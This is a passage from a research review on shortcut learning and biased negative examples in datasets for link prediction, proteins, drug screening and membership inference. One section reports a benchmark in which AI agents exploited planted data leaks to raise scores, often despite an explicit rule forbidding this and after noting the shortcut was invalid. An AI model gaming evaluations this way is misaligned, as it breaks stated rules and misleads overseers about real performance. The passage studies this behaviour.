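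Their theory also assumes that examples of the same kind are nearly identical. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop that assumption and find the bias in linear networks too. They model examples that fit the cue as large clusters and the exceptions as small ones. If the clusters' centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, a linear network trained on squared error gives each cluster's direction a weight of π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average spread of examples around their centres. With v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.05. With v = 0.001, both weights are close to 1, so the imbalance hardly matters.

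Squared error penalises scores that are too high as well as too low, so it does not reward ever larger margins. Lim and colleagues also show that the cue can still dominate when training controls the margins, and conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only major cause of shortcuts. This result is compatible with the guarantee of Puli and colleagues, which applies only when a core feature has exactly the same strength in every example. If the clusters have any spread, no linear model can make all the margins equal.

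Under all of these explanations, accuracy on the training data does not determine which feature a network learns, but the explanations imply different remedies. If slow convergence is the cause, training longer should reduce the reliance on the cue. If the network has memorised the exceptions, longer training does nothing. In Puli and colleagues' linear experiment, the model was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the data. Changing the error measure should help against gradient starvation and large margins, but less against the effect Lim and colleagues describe. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism accounts for all the failures, even in the simplest tasks, and later work has supported this.

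### Large pretrained models

All these experiments train a model on data that contains the cue. A large language model already has associations from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning can add more. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, divide a reasoning question into its logical structure, which determines the answer, and the events it mentions, which should not matter. The two are correlated in text about the real world, so a model given a question about lung cancer may favour an answer about smoking regardless of the question's logic.

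Their method replaces each event with a random capital letter, both in fine-tuning and at test time. With only 100 fine-tuning examples, models of about three billion parameters outperformed both models given ordinary fine-tuning and larger models on two reasoning benchmarks, including versions with unfamiliar events. This suggests that the events misled the models, but the replacement also makes unfamiliar test questions look much more like the training questions. The small models also relied on GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the questions.

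Gui and Ji also give the main argument for expecting larger and better pretrained models to rely on shortcuts less. If the training text is varied enough, the same events appear with many different logical structures, so irrelevant details no longer predict the answer, much as in a randomised experiment. GPT-5's perfect scores on the SimpleLogic-style puzzles fit this view, although they don't show whether a strong model would learn a sampler's cue during fine-tuning. In small networks, size alone doesn't fix the problem, since Hermann and colleagues found that extra layers made the bias worse.

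A pretrained model can also learn from solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In the Schubert tests, the models did not find the cue this way, but some of them found a perfect rule when they wrote programs. A model that misses a cue in one mode may therefore still use it in another.

### Agents that find the shortcut themselves

Gradient descent adjusts weights without recognizing the cue, and it favors large or linear features early in training. An AI agent (a language model that can run code and edit files) can inspect the data, notice that a column identifies the source of each row, and write a program that uses that column. The shortcuts that are easy for an agent therefore differ from those that are easy for gradient descent, as with the odd-or-even rule in the Schubert data.

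Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested how often agents take such an opportunity. They gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with 50 numeric features per row and asked them to get the best score on a public test set. Each task had a planted leak that worked on the public set but not on a hidden test set:

- In the entity-overlap task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user, with four rows in the training data and one in the public test set. The features explain about 40% of the variation in the target, and a fixed offset for each entity explains another 40%. An agent can estimate the offset by averaging the entity's training rows, but the hidden set has new entities.
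- In the near-duplicate task, every public test row has four almost identical training rows with exactly the same target. The target includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. Without the duplicates, no model can expect a typical error below 0.8, but copying the target from a duplicate gives an error of zero.
- In the no-signal task, the labels are coin flips. Any real gain over 50% on the public set comes from fitting those particular labels, for example by trying many models and keeping the luckiest.

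The first two leaks are overlaps between training and test data. None of the three comes from selecting positives and negatives differently, so the results are better evidence of agents' willingness to use a leak than of their ability to find one created by a sampler.

The agents' basic instructions were to optimise the score and not to use the test labels except through the scoring program. In half the runs, they also had a "validity rule", which was to reject any improvement that seemed to depend on leakage, duplicates, entity overlap or similar shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each submitted solution was "reward hacking", meaning it raised the score without doing the intended task. The table gives the percentage of runs they judged to be reward hacking.

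| Agent | Basic instructions | With validity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The overall rate was 57.1%, with 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the task with no signal. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Stronger models did not clearly have lower rates than weaker ones in the same family. Across both conditions, Claude Opus had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet (76.1% against 69.4%), and the two Gemini models had about equal rates.

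The figure for the basic instructions probably overstates cheating. Averaging a user's past results is ordinary practice if the model will serve the same users, and those instructions didn't mention that the hidden set would contain new users. The 54.0% under the validity rule is better evidence that agents break a rule, because that rule named entity overlap and duplication.

Even that figure includes some solutions an agent may have reached without looking for a leak. The judges could count a solution as reward hacking if its code was clean but its score collapsed on the hidden set. An agent that tries several standard models and keeps the best one may end up with a model that copies near-duplicates, much as a network learns a shortcut during training. Both judges labelled 681 runs as reward hacking. In 409 of these, at least one judge found the exploit directly in the submitted code.

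Many of the agents seem to have found the leak, judging by their notes. According to another language model that read the notes, agents in 59.3% of the 681 runs named the specific shortcut or questioned the method's validity, though most of these agents presented the shortcut as a success. The judges also make mistakes, and in a check that concentrated on difficult cases, each matched the human verdict in 19 of 25.

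Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no clear difference. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, the rate was 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it. The validity rule often changed the notes more than the solution. Where an agent took the shortcut both with and without the rule, the rule raised the share of runs whose notes called the shortcut invalid from 9.7% to 26.5%, but the agents still submitted the solutions.

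## Audits of datasets built from pairs, graphs and molecules

In many prediction tasks, a model must decide whether two things belong together, such as two questions with the same meaning, two people who know each other or two proteins that bind. The positives usually come from existing records. Hardly anyone records the negatives, and there are too many to include them all, since even 1,000 items form 499,500 pairs, so the dataset's designer has to pick or invent some. Researchers have audited several such datasets by withholding the input that the task is about, and on some of them models still got most of the answers right.

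### Duplicate questions on Quora

Quora, a question-and-answer website, published a dataset of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, predicted these labels without using the questions' text. They used three counts for each pair: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second one does, and how many other questions the dataset pairs with both. From these counts, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) classified 79.6% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network given the text of both questions got 82.6%. Fifteen simple text features, such as the number of shared words, gave 68.2%.

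The number of shared partners was the strongest cue and scored 79.7% by itself. Without it, the other two counts still scored about 75%.

Quora's description of the data suggests a cause. The original sampling method returned many more duplicates than non-duplicates, so Quora added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the questions added this way occur in only a few pairs. That would explain why two questions that both occur often are usually duplicates, while a frequent question and a rare one usually aren't. This explanation is a hypothesis, because they did not know every detail of how Quora chose the pairs.

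However the pairs were sampled, the sampling must have created the cue. In the complete set of question pairs, every question is paired once with every other question, so all three counts are the same for every pair and can't predict anything.

Someone comparing two new questions doesn't have these counts, because Zhang and colleagues computed them from the whole dataset, including the test pairs. A network that reads only the two questions doesn't have them either, but it could learn which questions, or which kinds of question, tend to occur often. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each distinct question in the training data with itself, which gave 517,970 pairs of identical sentences. A network that compared meanings should give them all about the same high score. Their network gave lower scores to questions that occur only once, and it labelled about one in ten of the pairs as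 non-duplicates.

Questions that occur once may also differ in other ways, such as by using rarer words. But the network had probably learned some of the sampling pattern, because the scores became more even when Zhang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs to weaken the link between counts and labels. When they applied similar weights to the test pairs, the accuracy of predictions based on the counts fell to 54.4%, and the accuracy of their text network fell from 84.0% to 78.8%.

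They ran the same audit on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. SICK appears twice because it has two sets of labels. The extra graph features describe in more detail which sentences the dataset pairs together.

| Dataset | Most common label | Three counts | Counts and extra graph features | Text network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 50.0 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 82.6 |
| ByteDance (fake news) | 68.6 | 78.2 | 85.7 | 86.5 |
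| SICK (similarity) | 50.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 70.2 |
| SICK (inference) | 56.7 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 71.3 |
| SNLI | 33.7 | 36.6 | 39.1 | 77.6 |
| MSRP | 66.5 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 70.6 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 35.6 | 32.1 | 32.7 | 66.9 |

Zhang and colleagues classify four of the six datasets as biased, including SNLI, where predictions from the three counts score only three points above guessing. The problem is serious in Quora and ByteDance. On ByteDance, predictions from the graph features come within a point of those from the network that uses the text.

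### What one sentence reveals about two

The sentences in SNLI reveal a lot about the label, though how they are paired reveals little. In each example, the first sentence (the premise) describes a photograph, and the model has to classify how the second (the hypothesis) relates to it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained a small language model on the hypotheses alone. It got 61.6% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 89.4% for the same type of model given both sentences.

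Most of these cues come from the people who wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, workers had to write a hypothesis for each of the three labels. An easy way to contradict a description is to deny it, and all 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the training data come with the contradiction label. Workers also contradicted descriptions of busy scenes by saying that people were asleep or at home. To write something that must be true, they often made the premise vaguer, changing a dog in a field to an animal outside. For the neutral label, they added a purpose that a photograph can't show, such as practising for a competition.

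The remedy for SNLI is therefore different from the one for Quora. Nobody wrote Quora's questions to fit a label, so choosing other pairs could have removed the cue, whereas choosing other photographs for SNLI would not have changed the workers' habits. The two causes overlap a little. Some SNLI workers reused one hypothesis for many premises, and Zhang and colleagues found that the more often a hypothesis occurs, the more likely it is to follow from its premise.

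Román Jaimes argues that the baseline for SNLI should be the hypothesis-only model's score, 61.6%, rather than the score from guessing. That is sensible, but we can't infer from it how many of the full model's answers depend on the cue in the hypothesis, because a model that really compares the sentences would also get most of the examples right that the hypothesis-only model does.

To test and retrain his model, he had a language model edit premises so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In the resulting pairs, a phrase like "nobody is" occurs equally often with two labels. Training partly on such pairs raised the share of pairs in which the model labelled both examples correctly from 63.5% to 81.0%. However, a model that can recognise edited premises could combine that cue with a phrase like "nobody is" to predict the label. This shortcut could also work on the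 test pairs, because they were produced by the same editing procedure as the training pairs.

### Why edges favour well-connected nodes

A network consists of nodes, such as people, and edges that connect some of them. The degree of a node is its number of edges. In link prediction, researchers hide some edges and ask a model to distinguish them from pairs of nodes with no edge. These unconnected pairs, called negatives, are usually chosen at random.

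Zhang and colleagues point out that Quora's question pairs also form a network, in which a question's degree is the number of times it occurs. That network exists only because Quora chose which questions to compare, whereas people in a social network have different numbers of friends whether or not anyone makes a dataset.

A node's degree, or number of edges, helps predict which nodes are connected. In a social network, someone with 50 friends is part of 50 friendships and someone with one friend is part of one, so a random friendship is 50 times as likely to include the more popular person. A random pair of people who aren't friends is about equally likely to include either of them. Preferential attachment, which scores a pair by multiplying their degrees, therefore tends to score friends higher than strangers.

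We can calculate how well the rule works if degrees have a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the degree, x, is normally distributed with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. The calculation has three steps:

- The end of a random edge is a node of degree k with a probability proportional to k times the share of nodes with that degree. This multiplies the normal density of x by eˣ, which moves its mean from μ to μ + σ² and leaves the standard deviation the same.
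- The logarithm of the product of two degrees is the sum of their logarithms. If the two ends of an edge are independent, this sum has mean 2μ + 2σ² for edges. For random pairs it has mean 2μ. (In a large, sparse network nearly all random pairs are non-edges.) The variance is 2σ² in both cases.
- The difference between a random edge's sum and a random non-edge's sum is therefore normal with mean 2σ² and standard deviation 2σ. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(2σ²/2σ) = Φ(σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function.

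If all nodes had the same degree, σ would be 0 and the AUC 0.5. The AUC rises to 0.69 at σ = 0.5, 0.84 at σ = 1 and 0.98 at σ = 2. With σ = 1, which is not extreme, a node one standard deviation above the median has about 2.7 times as many edges as the median node.

### The degree rule before and after matching

Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, report that a method based only on degree can be nearly optimal on the standard benchmark. They propose drawing the nodes for the negatives in proportion to degree, so that non-edges involve popular nodes as often as edges do. An earlier version of their study compared 26 methods on 90 networks. The degree rule had an average AUC of 0.83 and came thirteenth, ahead of half the methods. With matched negatives, its AUC fell to 0.54. (The published version covers 27 models and 95 networks, according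 to the accompanying post *degree bias in link prediction*.)

In *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) repeated the test on eight networks, from 105 political books to 7,066 Wikipedia users. They kept the hidden edges and the methods the same and changed only the negatives. The table gives the average AUC. Resource allocation scores two nodes by adding up their common neighbours, with less weight for neighbours that have many edges. The method in the last row adjusts this score using a measure of how dominant each node is in the network.

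| Method | All non-edges | Equal-sized random sample | Degree-matched sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of degrees | 0.7736 | 0.7725 | 0.5078 |
| Resource allocation | 0.9215 | 0.9218 | 0.8534 |
| Resource allocation with dominance | 0.9257 | 0.9256 | 0.8419 |

The degree rule drops to chance, while resource allocation loses about seven points but keeps most of its advantage over guessing. The loss is probably because two popular nodes often share neighbours by coincidence. The choice of negatives also determines which of the two better methods scores higher. Adding dominance raises the average AUC slightly with random negatives, but lowers the AUC on all eight networks with matched ones. Zhang and Zhao, who designed the adjustment, report that its gains disappear in the matched test.

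The result was more extreme on a network of dark-web sites, which people reach through the anonymising software Tor. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (Novák, Rečka and colleagues, 2026) studied 383 sites with 2,067 links between them. Two groups of directory sites, 55 sites in all, were the source of 94.8% of the links, and three quarters of the 383 sites had no outgoing links. A random negative therefore usually starts from a site that links to nothing, while a true link usually starts from a directory. Scoring each pair by the source's number of outgoing links times the target's number of incoming links gave an AUC of 0.976.

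Novák and colleagues first tried two other kinds of negatives meant to be hard, one based on the network's structure and the other on the sites' content. The degree rule did even better on these, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.989. Although the content-based negatives made the task easier for the degree rule, they made it harder for a model that used only the sites' text, whose AUC fell from 0.961 to 0.824.

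Drawing negatives in proportion to degree reduced the rule's AUC to 0.665. It fell to 0.550 when Novák and colleagues kept the source of each true link and replaced its target with an unlinked site that had about as many incoming links. Graph autoencoders, neural networks that learn a representation of each site from the links around it, still scored about 0.90 on this last test, so there is apparently more to learn about these links than degree. But if only a few unlinked sites have the right number of incoming links, the matching may choose the same ones repeatedly, and a network could learn to recognise them.

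### Whether the sampler is to blame

Aiyappa and colleagues write that the common sampling procedure has an implicit bias towards nodes with high degree. It takes a random share of the edges and a random share of the non-edges, so a pair's chance of selection depends only on its label. Such a sampler can't make degree a better predictor than it is among all pairs, according to the selection formula. Zhang and Zhao's figures confirm this, since the degree rule did almost equally well against every non-edge and against a random sample of them.

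The negatives here are too easy. Degree predicts who is connected to whom, but it is uninteresting for many purposes. A social network that recommended friends by degree would suggest its most popular members to everybody. Ranking pairs by degree can still get a high AUC, because most unconnected pairs consist of two people who both have few friends.

Matching, on the other hand, distorts the sample to cancel a true cue, as in the shared-border example. If the designer draws both nodes of a negative in proportion to degree, a non-edge between two nodes with 50 edges each is 2,500 times as likely to enter the dataset as one between two nodes with a single edge each. The matched score measures how well a method picks out edges among pairs of equally popular nodes. It is the better measure of whether a method has learned anything beyond popularity, but a method meant for the whole network may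 be right to use popularity.

The conclusion could be different if how the network was collected affects degree. The dark-web crawl stopped after 1,000 pages, and Novák and colleagues kept only links between pages in the crawl. Some sites without outgoing links may therefore link to pages that the crawl never reached. If so, the degree cue would come partly from the crawl rather than from how the sites link to each other.

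The standard advice has long been to test on every non-edge, and *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) recommends a complete, unsampled test set whenever possible. This avoids the inflated average precision that comes from sampling non-edges, though it doesn't make the negatives any harder. *Link Prediction without Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a network with 100,000 edges to find among 100 million pairs, and a model that ranks a million non-edges above all the edges. If the test includes all pairs, the average precision (the precision at each true edge in the ranking, averaged over the edges) is about 0.05, which is the relevant figure for anyone who has to go through the model's list from the top. If the test includes only 100,000 random non-edges, about 1,000 of them rank above the edges, and the average precision is about 0.95. The AUC is 0.99 in both tests.

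Another approach ranks all other nodes as possible partners for one node at a time, so that the first node's degree no longer matters. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance*, did this with graph neural networks on two large graphs. The models' predictions did not get steadily better for nodes with higher degree, and on one of the two graphs they got worse. But this kind of test is also biased by degree if it uses precision. Wang and colleagues prove that even an untrained model's precision for a node rises in proportion to the node's degree, because a node with more true partners gets more hits by chance.

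### A cue from the training batches

Link prediction can also have a leak that comes from how batches are sampled, which matching node degrees would not remove. Neural networks learn from small batches of examples, and in link prediction each batch is usually about half edges and half non-edges. Many of these networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch's average from each internal value and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so a pair's score depends on which other pairs are in the batch.

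In *Mini-Batch Class Composition Bias in Link Prediction*, Maguire and Dasmahapatra (2026) gave trained networks a batch of only true edges. Most of the networks classified about half of these edges as negative, although the same networks had done well on the usual tests. They had apparently learned to label half of any batch as negative.

As a remedy, Maguire and Dasmahapatra randomly varied the share of edges in each training batch. The effect on Hits@100, the share of true edges that score higher than the 100th-ranked non-edge, depended on the dataset. On a large graph of collaborations, one standard graph network's score fell from 42.0% to 16.4%. On another dataset, all six types of network improved by 1 to 6 points. The networks' representations also became more closely related to the nodes' classes, such as the subject of a scientific paper. Maguire and Dasmahapatra take this as a sign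 that the networks had learned more about the graph.

Their explanation may not account for all of the drop in scores. Knowing that half of a batch is positive helps a network set the threshold between "edge" and "no edge", but it doesn't identify which examples are positive. Hits@100 depends on the ranking, not the threshold. Some of the drop could therefore come from the random batches, which may make training less stable.

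### Negatives for protein interactions

Missing negatives are also a problem in biology. Experiments show that certain proteins bind to each other, but a pair with no recorded interaction may just be untested.

Ben-Hur and Noble (2006), in *Choosing negative examples for the prediction of protein-protein interactions*, examined the common practice of choosing negative examples by pairing proteins from different parts of the cell. Such proteins rarely meet, so the pairs are very likely to be true negatives, but a model can then do well by predicting where in the cell each protein belongs. Ben-Hur and Noble found that this practice made the task easier and inflated the accuracy estimates, whether or not the model used the proteins' sequences. Location is a real cue, since proteins have to meet to bind, but the sampling makes it much stronger by leaving out of the negatives the many pairs that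 share a location and don't interact.

Random pairs of proteins avoid this problem but bring back the degree problem. Some proteins have many recorded partners, partly because biologists have studied them more, so a model can often guess correctly that a test pair interacts when one of its proteins has many partners in the training data.

*Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction* (Bernett, Blumenthal and List, 2024) reports that, with a random split into training and test data, the published deep-learning methods it tested learned only from similarities between sequences and from each protein's number of interaction partners. The researchers also rewired the interaction network so that proteins kept roughly the same number of partners but the partners were arbitrary. Methods could still predict many of these meaningless interactions. When the researchers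 kept similar proteins from appearing in both training and test data, performance fell to about chance.

Similar sequences in the training and test data also contributed to that last result, so the rewiring test is better evidence about the effect of degree. Later models have done only somewhat better than chance on data without these leaks. A 2025 paper by Reim and colleagues reports the result in its title, *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau at an accuracy of 0.65*.

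### Decoys in drug discovery

In virtual screening, a computer searches a large collection of molecules for ones that might bind to a given protein. Chemists publish molecules that bind (actives) much more often than ones that don't, so benchmark designers add decoys, which are molecules they assume don't bind.

DUD-E, a widely used benchmark with 102 target proteins, has about 50 decoys for each active. Its designers matched the decoys to the actives on properties such as weight, electric charge and how easily the molecule dissolves in fat, so that a model couldn't succeed by, for example, picking out the heavier molecules. They also required the decoys to differ from the actives in chemical structure, to reduce the risk that a decoy would turn out to bind.

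This second requirement created a new cue. Some real molecules that look like an active don't bind to the protein, but the sampler excludes them. A model can therefore recognise the actives by their structure without considering the protein. Chemists tend to make many variations of a molecule that works, so the actives for one protein often resemble each other, which makes them easier to recognise.

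*Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance of deep learning in structure-based virtual screening* (Chen et al., 2019) tested whether neural networks were using these cues. The networks were supposed to learn from the three-dimensional fit between protein and molecule, but they did about as well with the protein removed from the input. Networks trained on a different collection of protein structures did no better on DUD-E than AutoDock Vina, a conventional program that estimates how well a molecule fits. This second comparison is a rough cross-sampler test, although the other collection differs from DUD-E in more than its negatives.

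A later benchmark, LIT-PCBA, replaces assumed negatives with molecules that laboratories had tested and found inactive. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (Huang, Knight and Naprienko, 2025) found identical and nearly identical molecules in its training and validation sets. A simple memorisation method with no learned parameters matched or beat the published results of advanced models. The duplicates are a fault in how the data was split, which using tested negatives does not fix.

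### Which receptors recognise which peptides

T cells are immune cells that detect infections using a surface receptor that binds to short protein fragments called peptides. Predicting which receptors bind to which peptides would help researchers design vaccines and treatments. Databases of receptor-peptide pairs mostly contain pairs that bind, so researchers have created negative examples in two main ways. They either combine the known peptides with receptors from a separate collection, usually from healthy people, or shuffle the known pairs so that each receptor is matched with a peptide from another pair.

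Dens and colleagues (2023), in *The pitfalls of negative data bias for the T-cell epitope specificity challenge*, show that the choice of negative examples can determine how well a model appears to perform. They examined an existing model designed to predict binding for peptides absent from its training data. Its negative examples used receptors from a separate collection. When Dens and colleagues tested the model in a more realistic setting, its performance dropped to chance. If the positive and negative receptors come from different sources, a model can ignore the peptide and just recognise the source.

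Shuffling removes this cue because the same receptors appear in both classes. However, one receptor can recognise several peptides, so some of the shuffled pairs labelled negative may really bind. Shuffling can also leave a cue in the peptides. Some peptides have thousands of known receptors and others only a few. If the designer draws each receptor's new peptide uniformly from the list, the common peptides will appear mostly in positive pairs and the rare ones mostly in negative pairs. Drawing each peptide as often as it occurs among the positives avoids this, much as degree matching does in a network.

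## Audits of tests for large language models

Several tests of large language models also take each class from a different source, as some T-cell datasets do. On some of these tests, a simple program that doesn't use the language model, or doesn't use the image, scored higher than the methods being tested.

### Texts from before and after a cutoff date

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It could reveal that a company used private or copyrighted texts, or that a model trained on a benchmark's questions. Tests of membership inference use texts from the training data (members) as positives and other texts (non-members) as negatives.

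Most methods, known as attacks, start from the model's loss on the text, which is low if the model predicts each word well. Models tend to predict their training texts slightly better than new ones. But some texts are easy for any model to predict, so many attacks are designed to correct for this. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib. Another subtracts the loss of a second model, called the reference model. A third, Min-K%, uses only the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

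To test an attack, researchers need to know which texts were in a model's training data (members) and which weren't (non-members). Many companies don't publish their training data, so researchers have often relied on dates. WikiMIA, a dataset from 2023, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members from event pages from 2023 onwards. A model trained between those dates was probably trained on the members and can't have been trained on the non-members.

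However, one can often tell members from non-members by reading them. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) wrote a program that finds the latest date in a snippet and guesses "member" if it is before 2023. It caught 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. A classifier that uses only which words occur caught 94.7%. The best published attack, which had access to a language model, caught 43.2%. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently found that a word classifier had an AUC of 0.988 on WikiMIA's shortest snippets. Its most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023.

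Das and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven other datasets. In the table, "caught at 1%" is the percentage of members correctly flagged when 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged. The AUC is also a percentage.

| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Event pages before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 on | Caught at 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 |
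| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 memorised | Books from 2023 on | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | Articles before March 2020 | Articles after August 2023 | AUC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| arXiv, all months | Papers before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Caught at 1% | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, one month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Caught at 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
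| LAION-MI | English image captions | Translated image captions | Caught at 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Gutenberg | Books put online before February 2019 | Books put online later | Caught at 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 |

In three of the rows, the blind method beats the best attack by less than one percentage point. Most of the blind methods also learned from labelled examples, which many attacks don't require. The BookMIA result is partly due to the same authors appearing in the classifier's training and test data. When Das and colleagues used different authors for training and testing, the blind AUC fell to 80.3%, below that of the best attack. But if a blind method scores far above chance, even without beating the best attack, an attack's high score is no longer good evidence that the attack detects membership.

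In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured how much attacks gain from the dates of the texts. They attacked Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, which is randomly split into training and test texts. On Wikipedia articles from this split, the best of five attacks on the largest model had an AUC of 0.579. When they replaced the non-members (the test articles) with articles from August 2023 or later and changed nothing else, the same attack's AUC rose to 0.796.

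That attack does use the model. A model probably finds newer articles harder to predict because they mention people and events it has never read about. The attack therefore detects that a text is new, which Duan and colleagues accept is a realistic task with practical uses. Newness is also a valid cue, since nothing written after a model's training can be in its training data. But the sampler makes the cue much stronger by leaving out older texts that the model never saw. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained on a novel from 2010 has to distinguish it from those older, unseen texts.

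### Attempts to match the two sets

Meeus and some of his colleagues had built the Gutenberg dataset themselves in 2023, and had tried to avoid a difference in dates by including only books first published between 1850 and 1910 in both classes. However, the non-members are books that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, added after February 2019. By then it had changed the standard text at the start of each book. For example, a link that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". The blind method of Das and colleagues used such changes to identify 55.1% of the members from the first 1,000 characters of each book.

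Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove such standard text. The AUC of their word classifier fell from 0.997 to 0.889, which is still very high. The later additions had fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs.

LAION-MI is a test for image models. Its members come from LAION, a large collection of images with English captions, and its non-members come from a similar collection in other languages. The designers translated the non-English captions and chose a subset in which the two classes were hard to distinguish on average. But a few of the original English captions contain Russian letters or unusual spaces, which the translation program rarely or never produces. Das and colleagues used such characters to identify 8.9% of the members.

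*FiMMIA* (2025) finds severe differences between the classes in most of the recent datasets it tests, but describes LAION-MI as mostly unaffected. This is compatible with the earlier result because *FiMMIA* uses the AUC. A rule that flags 8.9% of members and 1% of non-members, and can't distinguish the rest, has an AUC of only 0.54.

Removing non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data made the two classes easier to tell apart. Even in a random split, many non-members share passages with the training data, such as quotations or standard blocks of code. Duan and colleagues found that an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia non-members also occur in the Pile's training texts, compared with 76.9% for GitHub code. When they kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of Min-K% on biomedical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792, and that of the zlib attack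 on GitHub rose from 0.690 to 0.908.

Duan and colleagues warn that this filter creates a difference between the classes, and Meeus and colleagues measured that difference. Their word classifier performed at chance on the original random split for both biomedical papers and GitHub, but on the filtered data its AUC was 0.783 for biomedical papers and 0.860 for GitHub. The filter removes ordinary non-members and keeps the unusual ones but leaves the members unchanged, so selection depends on both the label and the text. A milder filter, which allows up to 80% overlap in longer sequences, left a clear difference only in the GitHub data.

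Researchers still use the strictly filtered data. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports results on it, on WikiMIA and on a newer dataset. The simplest attack it compares uses only the model's loss. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, this attack has an AUC of 0.879 on GitHub and 0.776 on biomedical papers, which is about as good as a classifier with no access to any language model.

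Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attacks that researchers had tested on data collected after the model's release. The consequences extend beyond attacks, because other studies had used such data to judge whether watermarks protect privacy or whether a model had "unlearned" part of its training data.

### Attacks on randomly split data

Both reviews recommend random splits, and most attacks do little better than guessing on randomly split data. When Meeus and colleagues ran eleven attacks on six parts of the Pile with the milder filter, leaving out GitHub, all the AUCs were between 0.46 and 0.54.

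*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets a random split from the order of training. Pythia's developers shuffled the texts before training and saved copies of the model during training. For each of these copies, the texts used before it was saved are members and the later ones are non-members, and both come from the same distribution. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six attacks on five Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

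These attacks approximate a stronger method that takes much more compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on random subsets of web text. To attack one model, they compared its loss on a text with the losses of 128 reference models, some of which had trained on that text. For models that trained on each text once, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, depending on model size. For one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model trained twice on half as much text. A model's loss therefore carries some information about whether a text was in its training data, but not much if the model trained on the text only once.

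Attacks that need little compute also work better on sequences repeated more often in the training data. Meeus and colleagues tested them on artificial sequences that researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, an open model. One attack's AUC rose from 0.54 for sequences planted 10 times to 0.70 for those planted 1,000 times, compared with 0.54 for a blind classifier.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. It matched members to non-members in length and word frequencies, and where possible in date and text quality. A blind word classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, and was within 0.02 of this in each of nine domains. The best attack, zlib, averaged 0.68.

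Results varied widely around this average, depending on the type of text. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the more effective attacks averaged 0.88, and they scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the newer OLMo 3. Maths text from the web was no easier to detect than other text. The reason is unclear. Shi and colleagues rule out the number of copies in the training data as the explanation, but an exact count would miss reworded versions of a problem. Some difference between the classes may also remain, because the blind check used word counts and the designers had already matched word frequencies. A classifier that uses word order would be a stricter check.

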